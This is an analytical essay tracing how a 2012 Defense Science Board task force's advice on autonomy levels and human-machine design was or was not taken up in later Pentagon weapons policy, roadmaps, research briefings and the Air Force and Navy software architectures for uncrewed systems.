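A label can describe a weapon poorly and still serve this purpose. In the earlier example, four functions with ten possible levels each allowed 10,000 combinations. If one of the functions were choosing targets, a line between levels 5 and 6 for that function would put 5,000 combinations on each side. A designer would need most of the detail that this line discards, but an official deciding only which weapons get a second look might not. The task force's argument that no single level can describe a whole system therefore does not count against the directive, which rarely needs such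 a description.

Step 4 of the argument, that the division of work can change during a mission, causes more difficulty. A Patriot crew, for example, can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The definition covers what a weapon "can" do, so a weapon with an automatic mode should count as autonomous even if its crew never uses that mode. But Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can operate autonomously. The category then depends on how a crew is supposed to use the weapon, which a commander can change much faster than engineers can redesign it.

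In FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon policy official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps developers had kept a person in charge of choosing targets to avoid it. Horowitz thought the policy had succeeded in establishing a commitment to human judgment. The absence of reviews is consistent with that, but it also means the boundary between the categories had hardly been a practical problem for anyone.

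The directive does use the word "levels" in its central requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but these are levels of human judgment, not of machine autonomy. The directive doesn't list them, so a reviewer has to decide what is appropriate for each weapon. The reviewer gets some of the freedom that the task force wanted designers to have, but not the questions about echelons, phases and trade-offs that were supposed to guide the designers.

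### Evidence of influence on the directive

The directive appeared soon after the task force's report and shares some ideas with it. Both treat autonomy as something a system's functions can have. The directive covers autonomous functions even in weapons with people aboard, so it does not assume that only uncrewed vehicles can have autonomy. It also lists failures of interaction between people and machines among the causes of accidental engagements.

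All of this can be explained without the task force. The Pentagon had already learned from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 how people and machines could fail together. A policy on the use of force would also naturally focus on the choice of target, whatever its drafters thought about scales of autonomy levels.

Paul Scharre links the directive more directly to the debate about levels. He led the working group that drafted the directive and later wrote about the three dimensions of autonomy. The steps in his first dimension are close to the directive's categories, but his article appeared after the directive and does not show that the task force shaped them.

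The 2023 revision largely kept those categories. Garamone reported for the Pentagon's news service in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) that commanders and operators were still required to take appropriate care. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a working group to oversee reviews and a full-page flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on development.

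The flowchart suits the directive's purpose better than a scale would because each question can concern something different, such as who selects the target or whether the weapon is defending a ship. A scale would have to reduce these differences to a single ranking. The task force had wanted designers to consider separate questions for a similar reason, although its questions were about how to design a system and the flowchart is about whether officials should approve one.

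### The next roadmap

The Pentagon's next roadmap for uncrewed systems, the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), is a better test of the advice's influence than the weapons directive, because it came from the office that had asked for the advice. Frank Kendall, who held Ashton Carter's former post, approved the roadmap.

The new edition has two main sections on autonomy, one about policy and one about technology. Neither contains the four-level table from the 2011 edition. They also don't mention the task force, its echelons or its trade spaces, so the table may have disappeared in an ordinary rewrite rather than because of the task force's advice.

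The policy section begins with an argument that the task force would have rejected. It quotes the military's definition of an unmanned aircraft, which can fly "under remote control or autonomous programming". From this the department concludes that an aircraft cannot be both remotely controlled and autonomous. The conclusion does not follow, because an aircraft can be both at once. On the road-watching drone, for example, the autopilot makes its corrections while a person points the camera.

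Later in the same section, the department takes a much better approach, writing that the relevant question is "Which activities or functions are appropriate for what level of automation?" Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan had wanted designers to ask this question, which keeps levels but applies them to functions.

The department uses landing as its example, reporting that most of its uncrewed aircraft landed themselves with very little human involvement, and did so more accurately, with fewer accidents and less training, than if people did more of the work. A person supervised the landing and could cancel it. The task force had recently listed automatic landing among the capabilities that the services neglected. Both accounts could be correct if most of the aircraft that landed themselves were small, while larger aircraft such as the Predator still needed a pilot to land them.

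The technology section returns to the ladder. It sets out the department's research in three periods:

| Period | Direction of research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | From automatic systems under human control toward systems that decide and react without people | Ground robots that plan their own paths with supplies for Marines |
| 2017–2022 | "Further along the scale from automatic to autonomous behavior" | One manager for several aircraft in transit; a robot "wingman" for Marines |
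| Beyond 2020 | "Higher levels of automation" | Teams of uncrewed systems in contested areas; fully autonomous ground robots with several roles |

This is close to what the task force had objected to, a sequence of milestones that ends in full autonomy. The 2011 table defined its four levels, while the new scale has two named ends and no numbered steps between them. A contract could hardly demand "level 3", which removes one possible source of harm. But a manager also could not use the scale to tell whether a robot had reached the next stage.

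In the plan for the Marines' ground robots, path planning comes in the first period, and better interaction with people, meant to enable "teaming and trust", comes in the second. This order fits the task force's claim that roadmaps concentrate on the machine and leave the people for later. It is only a plan, though, and the order may have been practical, since a robot that explained itself well would be of little use to Marines if it could not cross a field.

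The department also writes in the roadmap that as the level of autonomy increases, the services can save manpower or move people to other tasks. Including the second option makes the claim more cautious than a promise of smaller crews. But the roadmap does not address whether the new tasks will need more people than the old ones did, as happened when drones produced more video than analysts could examine.

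The roadmap's plan consists largely of moving to higher levels of autonomy. This is stronger evidence than the wording alone, since the task force also wrote loosely of increasing levels.

### The Army's robot at the back door

The same roadmap contains a section on Army research that is much closer to the task force's thinking. The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a research programme, divided a ground robot's abilities into thinking, looking, moving, talking and working. For each, it listed what a robot should be able to do and the barriers to doing it.

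The "talk" list includes acknowledging instructions, explaining its own behaviour, reporting information relevant to the mission and seeking guidance. The researchers thought existing robots could not explain what they were doing "primarily because they don't know". This finding is more useful than an autonomy level because a programmer could act on it by giving the robot and the soldiers a common way to represent the task, as the researchers proposed.

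An experiment planned for fiscal year 2014 would have used most of these abilities together. In the scenario, a unit of four or five soldiers approaches a building that a fugitive has entered. The commander cannot safely divide the unit, so he tells a robot to "cover the back door". The robot has to understand and acknowledge the order, work out which door he means, move to a safe position with a good view, and report anything important. It may have to enter the building and climb stairs before it returns.

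This robot would rank near the top of a level scale because it carries out a whole task from one short order. Its rank would give the designers almost no insight into why the task is hard. Much of the difficulty is in the order itself. The commander and the robot need the same idea of what "the back door" is, and the robot has to judge which events the commander would want to know about. The task force's echelon view directs attention to these problems of coordination between a team leader and a vehicle.

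The resemblance is not evidence that the task force's report influenced the roadmap. The roadmap takes the five abilities from the programme's annual plan for fiscal year 2012, which ended in the month the report became public. The two groups probably drew on the same research about teamwork, or reached similar conclusions from different problems.

The roadmap has a long section on "persistent resilience", but it uses the word differently from the task force, which was concerned with how a whole system handles unexpected conditions. The section is mostly about batteries, engines, materials and spare parts, and it defines resilience as the ability to keep providing the best possible service when a component has a problem. At the end, the department adds that an analysis should include communications, tactics and staffing as well as the vehicle. This is closer to the task force's meaning, but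 one sentence in a long section on hardware is unlikely to have had much effect on a design.

### The framework in a research briefing

The clearest official use of the framework is in Bornstein's March 2015 briefing to industry. He led the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated autonomy research across the military's laboratories. His slides give the task force's definition of autonomy, then its main recommendations, starting with the framework and its three facets: echelons, timelines and trade spaces.

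The same slide includes the advice to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle and to develop new methods of testing. It ends with the statement that neither the warfighter nor the machine is truly autonomous. It leaves out the advice to abandon levels. The board's covering letter of July 2012 also omits that advice, so a company could have learned about the framework from either source without learning that it was supposed to replace levels.

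The research plan that follows divides the work into machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and autonomous systems, teams of many machines, and testing. Each area has its own leaders, goals and list of hard problems. The plan does not reuse the three facets as headings.

This does not necessarily mean the group rejected the framework, which the task force had designed for people building a particular system for a particular mission. Research on how machines understand speech can serve a pilot, a team leader and a mission commander, before a flight and during it, so filing it under one echelon or phase would make little sense. The framework could have helped the group choose which problems to fund, for instance by showing that nobody was working on planning for mission commanders, but the briefing does not use it for that.

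The budget suggests that the group took interaction between people and machines seriously. The briefing puts funding for autonomy research at $149 million for fiscal year 2015. If the amounts on its chart are in the same order as the labels, human-machine interaction received $73 million, or 49%, and perception and reasoning received $51 million. The task force had complained that earlier research neglected both. Without comparable figures for the years before 2012, the chart doesn't show whether spending had changed.

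Parts of the framework reappear in the details of the slides. Researchers working on human interaction wanted a "system" that includes both the human and the machine and can adjust who decides as the situation changes. This combines the task force's idea of a joint human-machine system with its timeline view. Researchers working on teams of machines wanted to balance one vehicle's aims against the group's, which is similar to the trade-offs under "impact" and "perspectives". The slides do not attribute these goals to the task force.

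The briefing describes the first of these goals in terms of levels. The joint system should adjust "the level of authority and decision-making", and the briefing calls a "dynamically changing level of interaction" a hard problem. Bornstein's group evidently considered levels that change during a mission compatible with the task force's framework. The framework has no vocabulary for the different ways of sharing a function, so the researchers had to take one from elsewhere.

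One of the projects avoids the need for a fixed level of autonomy. An Air Force team was building a "Playbook"-style interface for several vehicles guarding a base, which would let the operator choose how much to delegate each time. The designers still have to decide what the software does within a play and what it checks with the operator, but they can leave part of this function allocation to the operator, who knows the situation.

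The testing plan fits the task force's views less well. Its middle-term goal is to demonstrate "semi-autonomous" hardware, and its long-term goal is to assemble the evidence for "a fully autonomous system". These goals imply two levels of autonomy, although the briefing opened by denying that any machine is truly autonomous. The testers may have used "fully autonomous" to mean only that the system would perform its task without human help. But the order of the goals still implies that semi-autonomous systems are easier to test, which is doubtful because testers of a system that shares control with an operator have to examine the operator's possible mistakes as well as the machine's. The briefing also lists the handoff between the two as a hard problem.

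### Levels by function in the Air Force

The Air Force openly brought levels back in 2015, in the first volume of its study *Autonomous Horizons*. The volume came from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, then Mica Endsley, one of the main defenders of levels. It proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task, a function or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between people and machines as circumstances change. The functions would have varying levels of autonomy, from manual control through advice and supervision to full autonomy.

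Endsley's position accepts most of what the task force said about functions and time but rejects its conclusion. She had worked on intermediate levels since the 1990s, so her position need not have been a response to the task force. Still, her case shows that a senior scientist in the department could read the same body of research and give the opposite advice about levels.

The second volume was written under her successor, Greg Zacharias, in 2019. It organises its advice around proficiency, trust and flexibility instead of levels. One of its principles is that a machine should be able to switch between the roles of subordinate, peer and supervisor. These roles are ranked by authority, so they partly serve as a level scale. Officers can also picture them more easily than "level 4", because they already work with subordinates and supervisors. But each role covers many functions. A subordinate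 may decide a great deal alone, so calling a drone a subordinate does not settle whether it may change its route.

The two volumes make it hard to describe the Air Force as either for or against autonomy levels. Its vocabulary changed under a new chief scientist, which suggests the choice depended a good deal on who was writing.

### A second study and a narrower definition

The Defense Science Board returned to autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), under different co-chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen. The study's covering letters and the opening of its summary focus on speeding up the use of autonomy, creating demand for it among the forces, and widening the range of available technology. They do not rank systems by level or mention the 2012 framework. Ten example projects were meant to demonstrate the value of autonomy.

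Trust is the central idea in the summary. A system should be trustworthy in the missions it was designed for, and people should be able to tell during use whether it is still working within its "envelope of competence" and to act if it is not. This overlaps with the task force's concern about brittleness, because a brittle machine does the most damage when its operators do not know that it has left the conditions it can handle.

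The 2016 study had reason to move on from the framework because its scope was broader. The 2012 task force had dealt mainly with uncrewed vehicles, while the new study covered all military uses of autonomy, including software that defends networks and plans air operations. Echelons and timelines could still apply to such software, but the framework was a method for designing one system, which made it less useful to a study about removing obstacles across a whole department.

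The change in definition is more significant. In 2012, the task force's first definition covered any capability that makes an action "automatic" or self-governing. The 2016 study excludes systems that follow fixed rules without deviation. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to compose and choose among different courses of action itself, based on its knowledge of the world and the situation.

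A drone that follows a fixed rule to turn for home whenever it loses its radio link is using autonomy under the first definition but is only automated under the later one. An officer who applied the later definition to the task force's call for more autonomy could miss its cheapest and best-proven recommendations, such as automatic landing and return to base.

The Pentagon's roadmap for fiscal years 2017 to 2042, published in 2018, adopted nearly the same distinction between automated and autonomous systems. It places future uncrewed systems on a spectrum from remote control to nearly full autonomy, with the mission determining how much autonomy each one needs. Basing autonomy on the mission agrees with Scharre's advice to build enough for the job. The spectrum resembles the task force's own continuum and has the same fault.

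That roadmap treats autonomy and human-machine collaboration as two of its four themes. This gives collaboration more prominence than it had in 2011, but it also makes it easier for one group to build the autonomy and another to work out the collaboration afterwards, whereas the task force had wanted a single design for both.

The Army's 2017 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems keeps the word "level", defining autonomy as the level of independence that people grant a system to carry out a given task. The level is a permission, in the sense of Bradshaw and colleagues' "self-directedness", and it applies to one task. This definition answers the main conceptual objection to levels, but it doesn't specify how much independence an officer should grant.

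### The 2026 order to rewrite the weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 became a political issue again in June 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered a rapid update, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the Secretary of Defense (Gallego 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the deadline was 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and that the department must now review the directive every year.

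On 24 July, Tan said the update was still pending. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available version of the policy, but it may not be the one in force.

Gallego's concerns are mainly about speed. He asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Testing and human judgment were both important to the task force, but neither depends on whether the new directive contains a scale of autonomy levels. The directive could require more or less testing with or without one.

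CSIS's proposal bears more directly on how to describe autonomy. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose a program at headquarters uses video from several drones to pick out a truck as a target, then sends the truck's position to an armed aircraft, which flies there and fires. An inspector who examined only the aircraft would find a simple machine that attacks whatever position it receives, and would miss the program that chose the target.

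This problem would be visible in the task force's echelon view but not in a level assigned to the aircraft. CSIS's proposal would not need the whole framework, however, because the directive could keep its present categories and apply them to the whole system from the sensor to the strike. The hard part would be deciding where that system ends, since a large headquarters may use the same software for many weapons.

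The categories now have consequences outside the Pentagon, which makes them difficult to abandon. The U.S. Congress legislated on waivers of the directive's requirements in *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. If a weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, there is no review to waive, so the definition affects what Congress hears about.

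Companies rely on similar terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract early in 2026 because they removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A contract with such a limit needs a way to tell which weapons it covers. The task force's framework could not provide one, because it lists trade-offs to help people design systems well and does not define a category of weapons.

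Tan describes the directive as defining "different levels of autonomy". That is a natural reading, though the directive's categories overlap and do not rank human control consistently. The directive sorts weapons mainly by one decision, so if an experienced reader still sees levels in it, removing the word from official texts would probably not stop people from thinking in levels.

The Pentagon's newest plans for drones concern organisation more than definitions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November about a new command that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The command is supposed to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The published passages don't mention autonomy levels or the framework, which is unsurprising in a short memorandum about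 deadlines.

One of those deadlines, 4 December 2026, was for directing the services to set up career fields for robotics. The task force had worried that operators were learning to use equipment in combat, and Hawley that Patriot crews changed jobs before they became experts. A career field could help with both problems if it kept people in the work long enough. In the memorandum, the command's mission is mostly to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, so the new specialists may supervise many more machines than their predecessors did.

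The table summarises how the main documents treat the two halves of the task force's advice.

| Document | Date | Treatment of levels | Use of the 2012 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012; revised January 2023 | Sorts weapons into categories, mainly by who selects the target | Not part of its categories |
| Roadmap for 2013–2038 | January 2014 | Drops the four-level table from its autonomy sections but keeps a scale from automatic to autonomous | Absent from its autonomy sections |
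| Community of Interest briefing | March 2015 | Wants levels of authority that change during use | Repeats it on a slide, then organises research differently |
| *Autonomous Horizons*, first volume | 2015 | Gives functions levels that can change | Proposes "flexible autonomy" instead |
| Board's second study | June 2016 | No ranking in the opening summary | Not mentioned in the opening summary |
| Army robotics strategy | 2017 | Defines autonomy as a level of independence for a task | Not part of its definition |
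| Roadmap for 2017–2042 | 2018 | Uses a spectrum | Organised by four other themes |
| *Autonomous Horizons*, second volume | 2019 | Emphasises changing roles | Organised by proficiency, trust and flexibility |

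## What acquisition programmes did with the framework

The task force wanted its advice to reach drones through the people who write requirements, sign contracts and run tests. The Defense Science Board gives them five main jobs:

- Officials who approve programmes should use the reference framework to assess each proposed design.
- Every design should specify how people interact with the system and which decisions they delegate to it.
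- The services should buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, and the government should own it, including the source code.
- Each service should start at least one open software project, preferably for a vehicle it already has.
- The department should create tests for machines whose responses nobody can fully predict.

The task force gave its advice on software because most uncrewed systems of the time ran on software their makers owned, so the government had to return to the original contractor for every improvement. It also endorsed an earlier panel's goal of delivering useful software upgrades in 18 months or less, far faster than a service can replace an aircraft.

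### The framework in programme documents

Murphy applied the framework to the Surfside drone flights after the event, and Bornstein repeated it in a research briefing, but neither case involved buying a system. Two later projects that separate autonomy software from vehicles are more relevant to acquisition. The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a standard for connecting software to drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) serves a similar purpose for uncrewed boats and submarines.

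The main public descriptions of these projects do not mention the task force, its three views or its five trade-offs. These descriptions include two sets of slides, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) and the Navy's *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023), and the official web page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The Air Force's 2026 announcements about its new drones do not mention the task force or its framework either.

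These are overviews and publicity, so somebody may still have used the framework in a requirement, design review or test plan. Programmes do not publish all such papers, and the Navy limits even the working versions of its interface specifications to government and contractors. Still, if every programme had adopted the framework, as the task force wanted, the officials who explain these programmes to industry would probably have used its vocabulary, and these documents show no sign of it.

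The framework would have been useful to the Air Force. Open Arsenal describes a test in which an operator on the ground commanded a drone for more than four hours. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Air Force demonstrated control of another drone from an F-22 fighter in flight. A drone that needs approval before changing route is at level 5 in either arrangement. But an operator on the ground can give it full attention, while a fighter pilot also has to fly the fighter and may have to evade an enemy. A designer using the echelon and timeline views would have to decide who handles approvals when the pilot is busy.

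### How the Air Force divides the software

The drones in these tests are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots they accompany. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 150 of them by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000 drones of various types.

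A-GRA divides each aircraft's software into two parts. "Flight autonomy" performs the primary flight functions and is supplied by the aircraft's maker. "Mission autonomy" handles tactics and the mission, and can come from another company. The government owns the interface between them, which defines the information and commands they exchange. On the earlier road-watching drone, for example, the mission software might plan a route around a storm, while the flight software kept the aircraft stable as it flew that route.

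Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that software companies work from a common development kit and the aircraft makers integrate the two parts. When the Air Force published the standard on 28 July 2026, it said in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that it expects to update the mission software without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness, because that software is separate from safety-critical systems.

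This division is a kind of function allocation, but the task force's framework is for deciding whether a person or a computer should do a job, while A-GRA determines which company's software does it. A programme could divide the software perfectly between two suppliers and still give the pilot too much to supervise.

The Air Force also departed from the task force's advice on ownership. In June 2026 it put six companies in a pool from which it can license mission software for six years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI received the first production options. They will compete in up to two six-month phases, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

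Licensing makes it easier to replace software but not necessarily to modify it. Suppose the mission software sends a drone home too early when fuel runs low. If the government owned the source code, it could hire any competent contractor to change that rule. With only a licence, it might have to ask the original vendor or switch to a rival's whole program, which could have different faults. Competition gives the vendor a reason to fix the problem, but less of one if the losing companies stop developing their software.

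### What the flights have demonstrated

Both drones moved from ground tests to flight tests in 2025. By February 2026, Collins's software was flying on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on the Anduril aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The Air Force took this as proof that A-GRA works across different aircraft and vendors. The four-hour flight under a ground operator's commands used Collins's software, Sidekick.

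These two pairings show that an outside company's software can fly each aircraft, but not that either program can move to the other aircraft, as "portable" software should. Two later demonstrations are better evidence. The YFQ-44A switched in flight from Shield AI's Hivemind to Lattice, Anduril's own program. Hivemind also flew a second type of aircraft, Northrop Grumman's Model 437, through patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres before that aircraft switched back to Northrop's software.

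One successful switch shows that switching is possible, but is little evidence of how reliable it is. Even a procedure that failed one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 attempts without a failure (0.9³⁰). The published accounts describe successes but not the number of attempts, so they cannot support an estimate of the failure rate.

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. YFQ-42A test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. The article does not specify whether the fix was in the flight software or the mission software. If it was in the flight software, the Air Force could not simply have used A-GRA to swap in another vendor's program, because the flight software comes with the aircraft.

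In later flights, Hivemind enabled several of the drones to fly in formation and practise air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). News came on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). These flights are evidence that the aircraft and software work in increasingly demanding conditions, but they are weaker evidence about the architecture, since a single company's closed system might have done the same.

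### The tests the task force wanted

Traditional military testing repeats a scripted task and compares the result with a written specification. The task force thought this would not suit a machine that can reach the same goal in several ways. Testers would have to judge whether the machine achieved the mission and whether its decisions were justified. They would also need models that predicted its behaviour and attached a degree of confidence to those predictions, as IBM's Watson did with its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

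Safety rules were another obstacle. Test ranges confined uncrewed vehicles to scripted paths, and often aborted the test or sometimes destroyed the vehicle if it strayed. A drone could therefore fail a test for sensibly flying around a storm. The task force pointed to long-range missile tests, where some ranges instead calculated the risk to people and property. But that method needs a good model of what the vehicle might do, which testers did not yet have for autonomous systems.

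One much cheaper suggestion from the task force was to have a person play the machine's part, secretly or openly, before the real machine was ready. Operators could then try working with it and find out what they wanted it to report. This could expose a bad division of work while it was still cheap to change.

The 2026 flights match some of this advice. Control from an F-22 brings a likely user into the test, and a digital target lets testers combine a real aircraft with a simulated opponent. The task force also wanted tests to include indirect users, such as commanders, and to measure whether operators trusted the machine appropriately. Public accounts of the flights mention neither, although the Air Force may have done both.

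Separate software makes these human tests more important. Two aircraft and three funded software vendors give six combinations, and each new version could change how a drone behaves. If the flight software stays the same, engineers may not need to repeat every airworthiness test, but a pilot who has learned that one program breaks formation early to avoid a threat could be surprised by another that waits. In its slides, the Air Force promises a "common user experience" across vendors. Common displays would help, but the pilot also needs to know what the drone will do, which an interface standard alone cannot ensure. Johnson and colleagues call this predictability in their work on coactive design.

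### The Navy's boats and submarines

The Navy had a similar problem with proprietary connections. Each combination of vehicle, mission, payload and control system could require its own software. For example, five vehicles, four payloads and three control systems make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. With a single standard, engineers in the simplest case need only make the 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 parts comply with it.

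UMAA defines "services", which are small jobs or pieces of information that different programs can share. One service might report the fuel level and another control the rudder. The services communicate over a common data network, where one program publishes information and any other can subscribe to it. The developers of a new mission program can then use the fuel level without learning how a particular boat's fuel sensor works.

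Wilhelm warns that UMAA is "NOT 'plug and play'", because engineers still have to make the services work together. Open Arsenal is less cautious about A-GRA, promising "Plug-and-Play Brains" and software swaps in hours rather than months. Wilhelm's view is closer to that of the task force, which warned that plug-and-play modules on maritime systems were likely to cause failures. Even if two programs use the same format for fuel readings, they may apply different rules for how much fuel the boat should keep in reserve.

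MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, calls UMAA "both a solution and a challenge" in an article about small, cheap uncrewed boats. Complying with a standard adds costs, which may be a larger burden on an expendable boat than on a large submarine.

The Navy's project covers only the software on board, including cooperation between vehicles. A separate project, the Common Control System, provides the operator's controls. The two share a data model, so a "waypoint" should mean the same thing on the boat and on the operator's screen, but this does not ensure that the operator can see on the screen why the boat abandoned the waypoint. Murphy and Shields included operator control and human supervision in the software to be separated from the vehicle. The Navy has also separated the autonomy from the operator's controls, although the task force most wanted joint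 design there.

| | Task force's advice | A-GRA | UMAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the vehicle | Autonomy software, especially operator control and supervision | Mission software | Common services on board; operator controls are another project |
| Government ownership | The software and its source code | The interfaces | The interfaces |
| First use | Preferably an existing vehicle | New combat drones | A growing family of boats and submarines |
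| Pace | Useful upgrades in 18 months or less | Six-month phases of competition | Interface releases planned every four months |

The figures for pace are not strictly comparable, because a new interface document does not give an operator a new capability. But they show that both services planned to change software much more often than vehicles.

### Where the idea of separation came from

The Navy's programme office for uncrewed maritime systems set up a team in 2018 to develop UMAA, according to Seapower's *Navy Requests Information for Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture*. Its stated aims were to reduce costs and avoid creating several conflicting systems. In its request to industry, the U.S. Navy (2018) asked for common software that was "independent of a particular mission and vehicle platform". This is very close to the task force's advice, but the Navy could have reached the same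 idea without it.

Wilhelm traces related standards back much further. The Office of the Secretary of Defense chartered a working group on a common architecture for ground robots in 1997 and another on control systems for uncrewed aircraft in 2009. It promoted the aircraft standard for maritime use in 2013, and UMAA uses a data model from that effort. The task force's report came out a year before the promotion and could have encouraged it, but Wilhelm does not connect them.

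The task force did not present separation as a new idea either. Its report listed five open software efforts already under way, including one at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center to reuse autonomy modules across undersea vehicles. An Air Force laboratory had a programme for controlling teams of drones of different types. The task force asked the department to speed up and expand such work. A later programme that used separation could have taken the idea from these projects without anyone reading the 2012 report.

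The Air Force's main reasons for A-GRA are to escape dependence on one supplier ("vendor lock") and to introduce new software faster than its adversaries. The task force shared the complaint about suppliers, but it also hoped that a separate software programme would stop managers from neglecting the people who work with the machine. The Air Force's slides list a common user experience and a need for fewer people among the benefits, but they focus far more on interfaces and competition.

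Later practice therefore matches the task force's advice on separation more closely than its other advice, though without the ownership of source code that the task force wanted. There is little evidence that the task force caused this separation. The earlier projects and the ordinary wish to avoid paying one contractor indefinitely are enough to explain it.

### Levels, functions and tasks in current programmes

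None of the Air Force and Navy documents described here requires a numbered level of autonomy. The closest they come is the Air Force's use of "semi-autonomous" for the combat drones and their flights. The Pentagon's weapons directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one for which a person selects the targets. But a "semi-autonomous flight" may involve no target, so here the word seems to mean only that a person directs the aircraft while software does much of the flying.

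The absence of numbers fits the task force's advice to abandon levels, but the engineers probably left levels out because interface standards have little use for them, not because of that advice. A programmer connecting mission software to a rudder needs to know the command, its units and how the rudder will respond, and "Level 4" specifies none of these.

UMAA is the clearest example of specification by function. It sorts services into groups such as manoeuvre, communications and situational awareness. One service, for instance, is a command to control velocity. The Air Force also assigns development work by function. Merlin Labs, for example, is working on contingency management for A-GRA, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*. The software is supposed to detect faults, recover from failures and adapt to changes in the mission.

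Contingency management would cross the task force's tiers, from the vehicle to the mission commander. If an engine loses power, the software might correctly determine that the drone can still fly, but the commander would have to know that it could no longer reach the target. A contract can reasonably use one term for the whole job, but the designers still have to work out who needs to know about each fault.

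The Air Force's payment terms come closer to specification by mission task. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a vendor's software provides a combat capability that meets its users' needs and reflects their feedback. This gives operators influence, and it resembles the task force's recommendation that their experience should shape later designs. Raising a function's autonomy level would not earn a vendor the full fee unless the change helped in combat.

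Buyers who pay by results still need to examine how much of the work the human does. Suppose two programs complete the same patrol, but one needs five commands from the pilot and the other needs 50. A requirement that mentioned only the patrol would treat them as equal. The pilot's feedback should reveal the difference, as long as the Air Force asks for it after demanding flights, not only easy ones.
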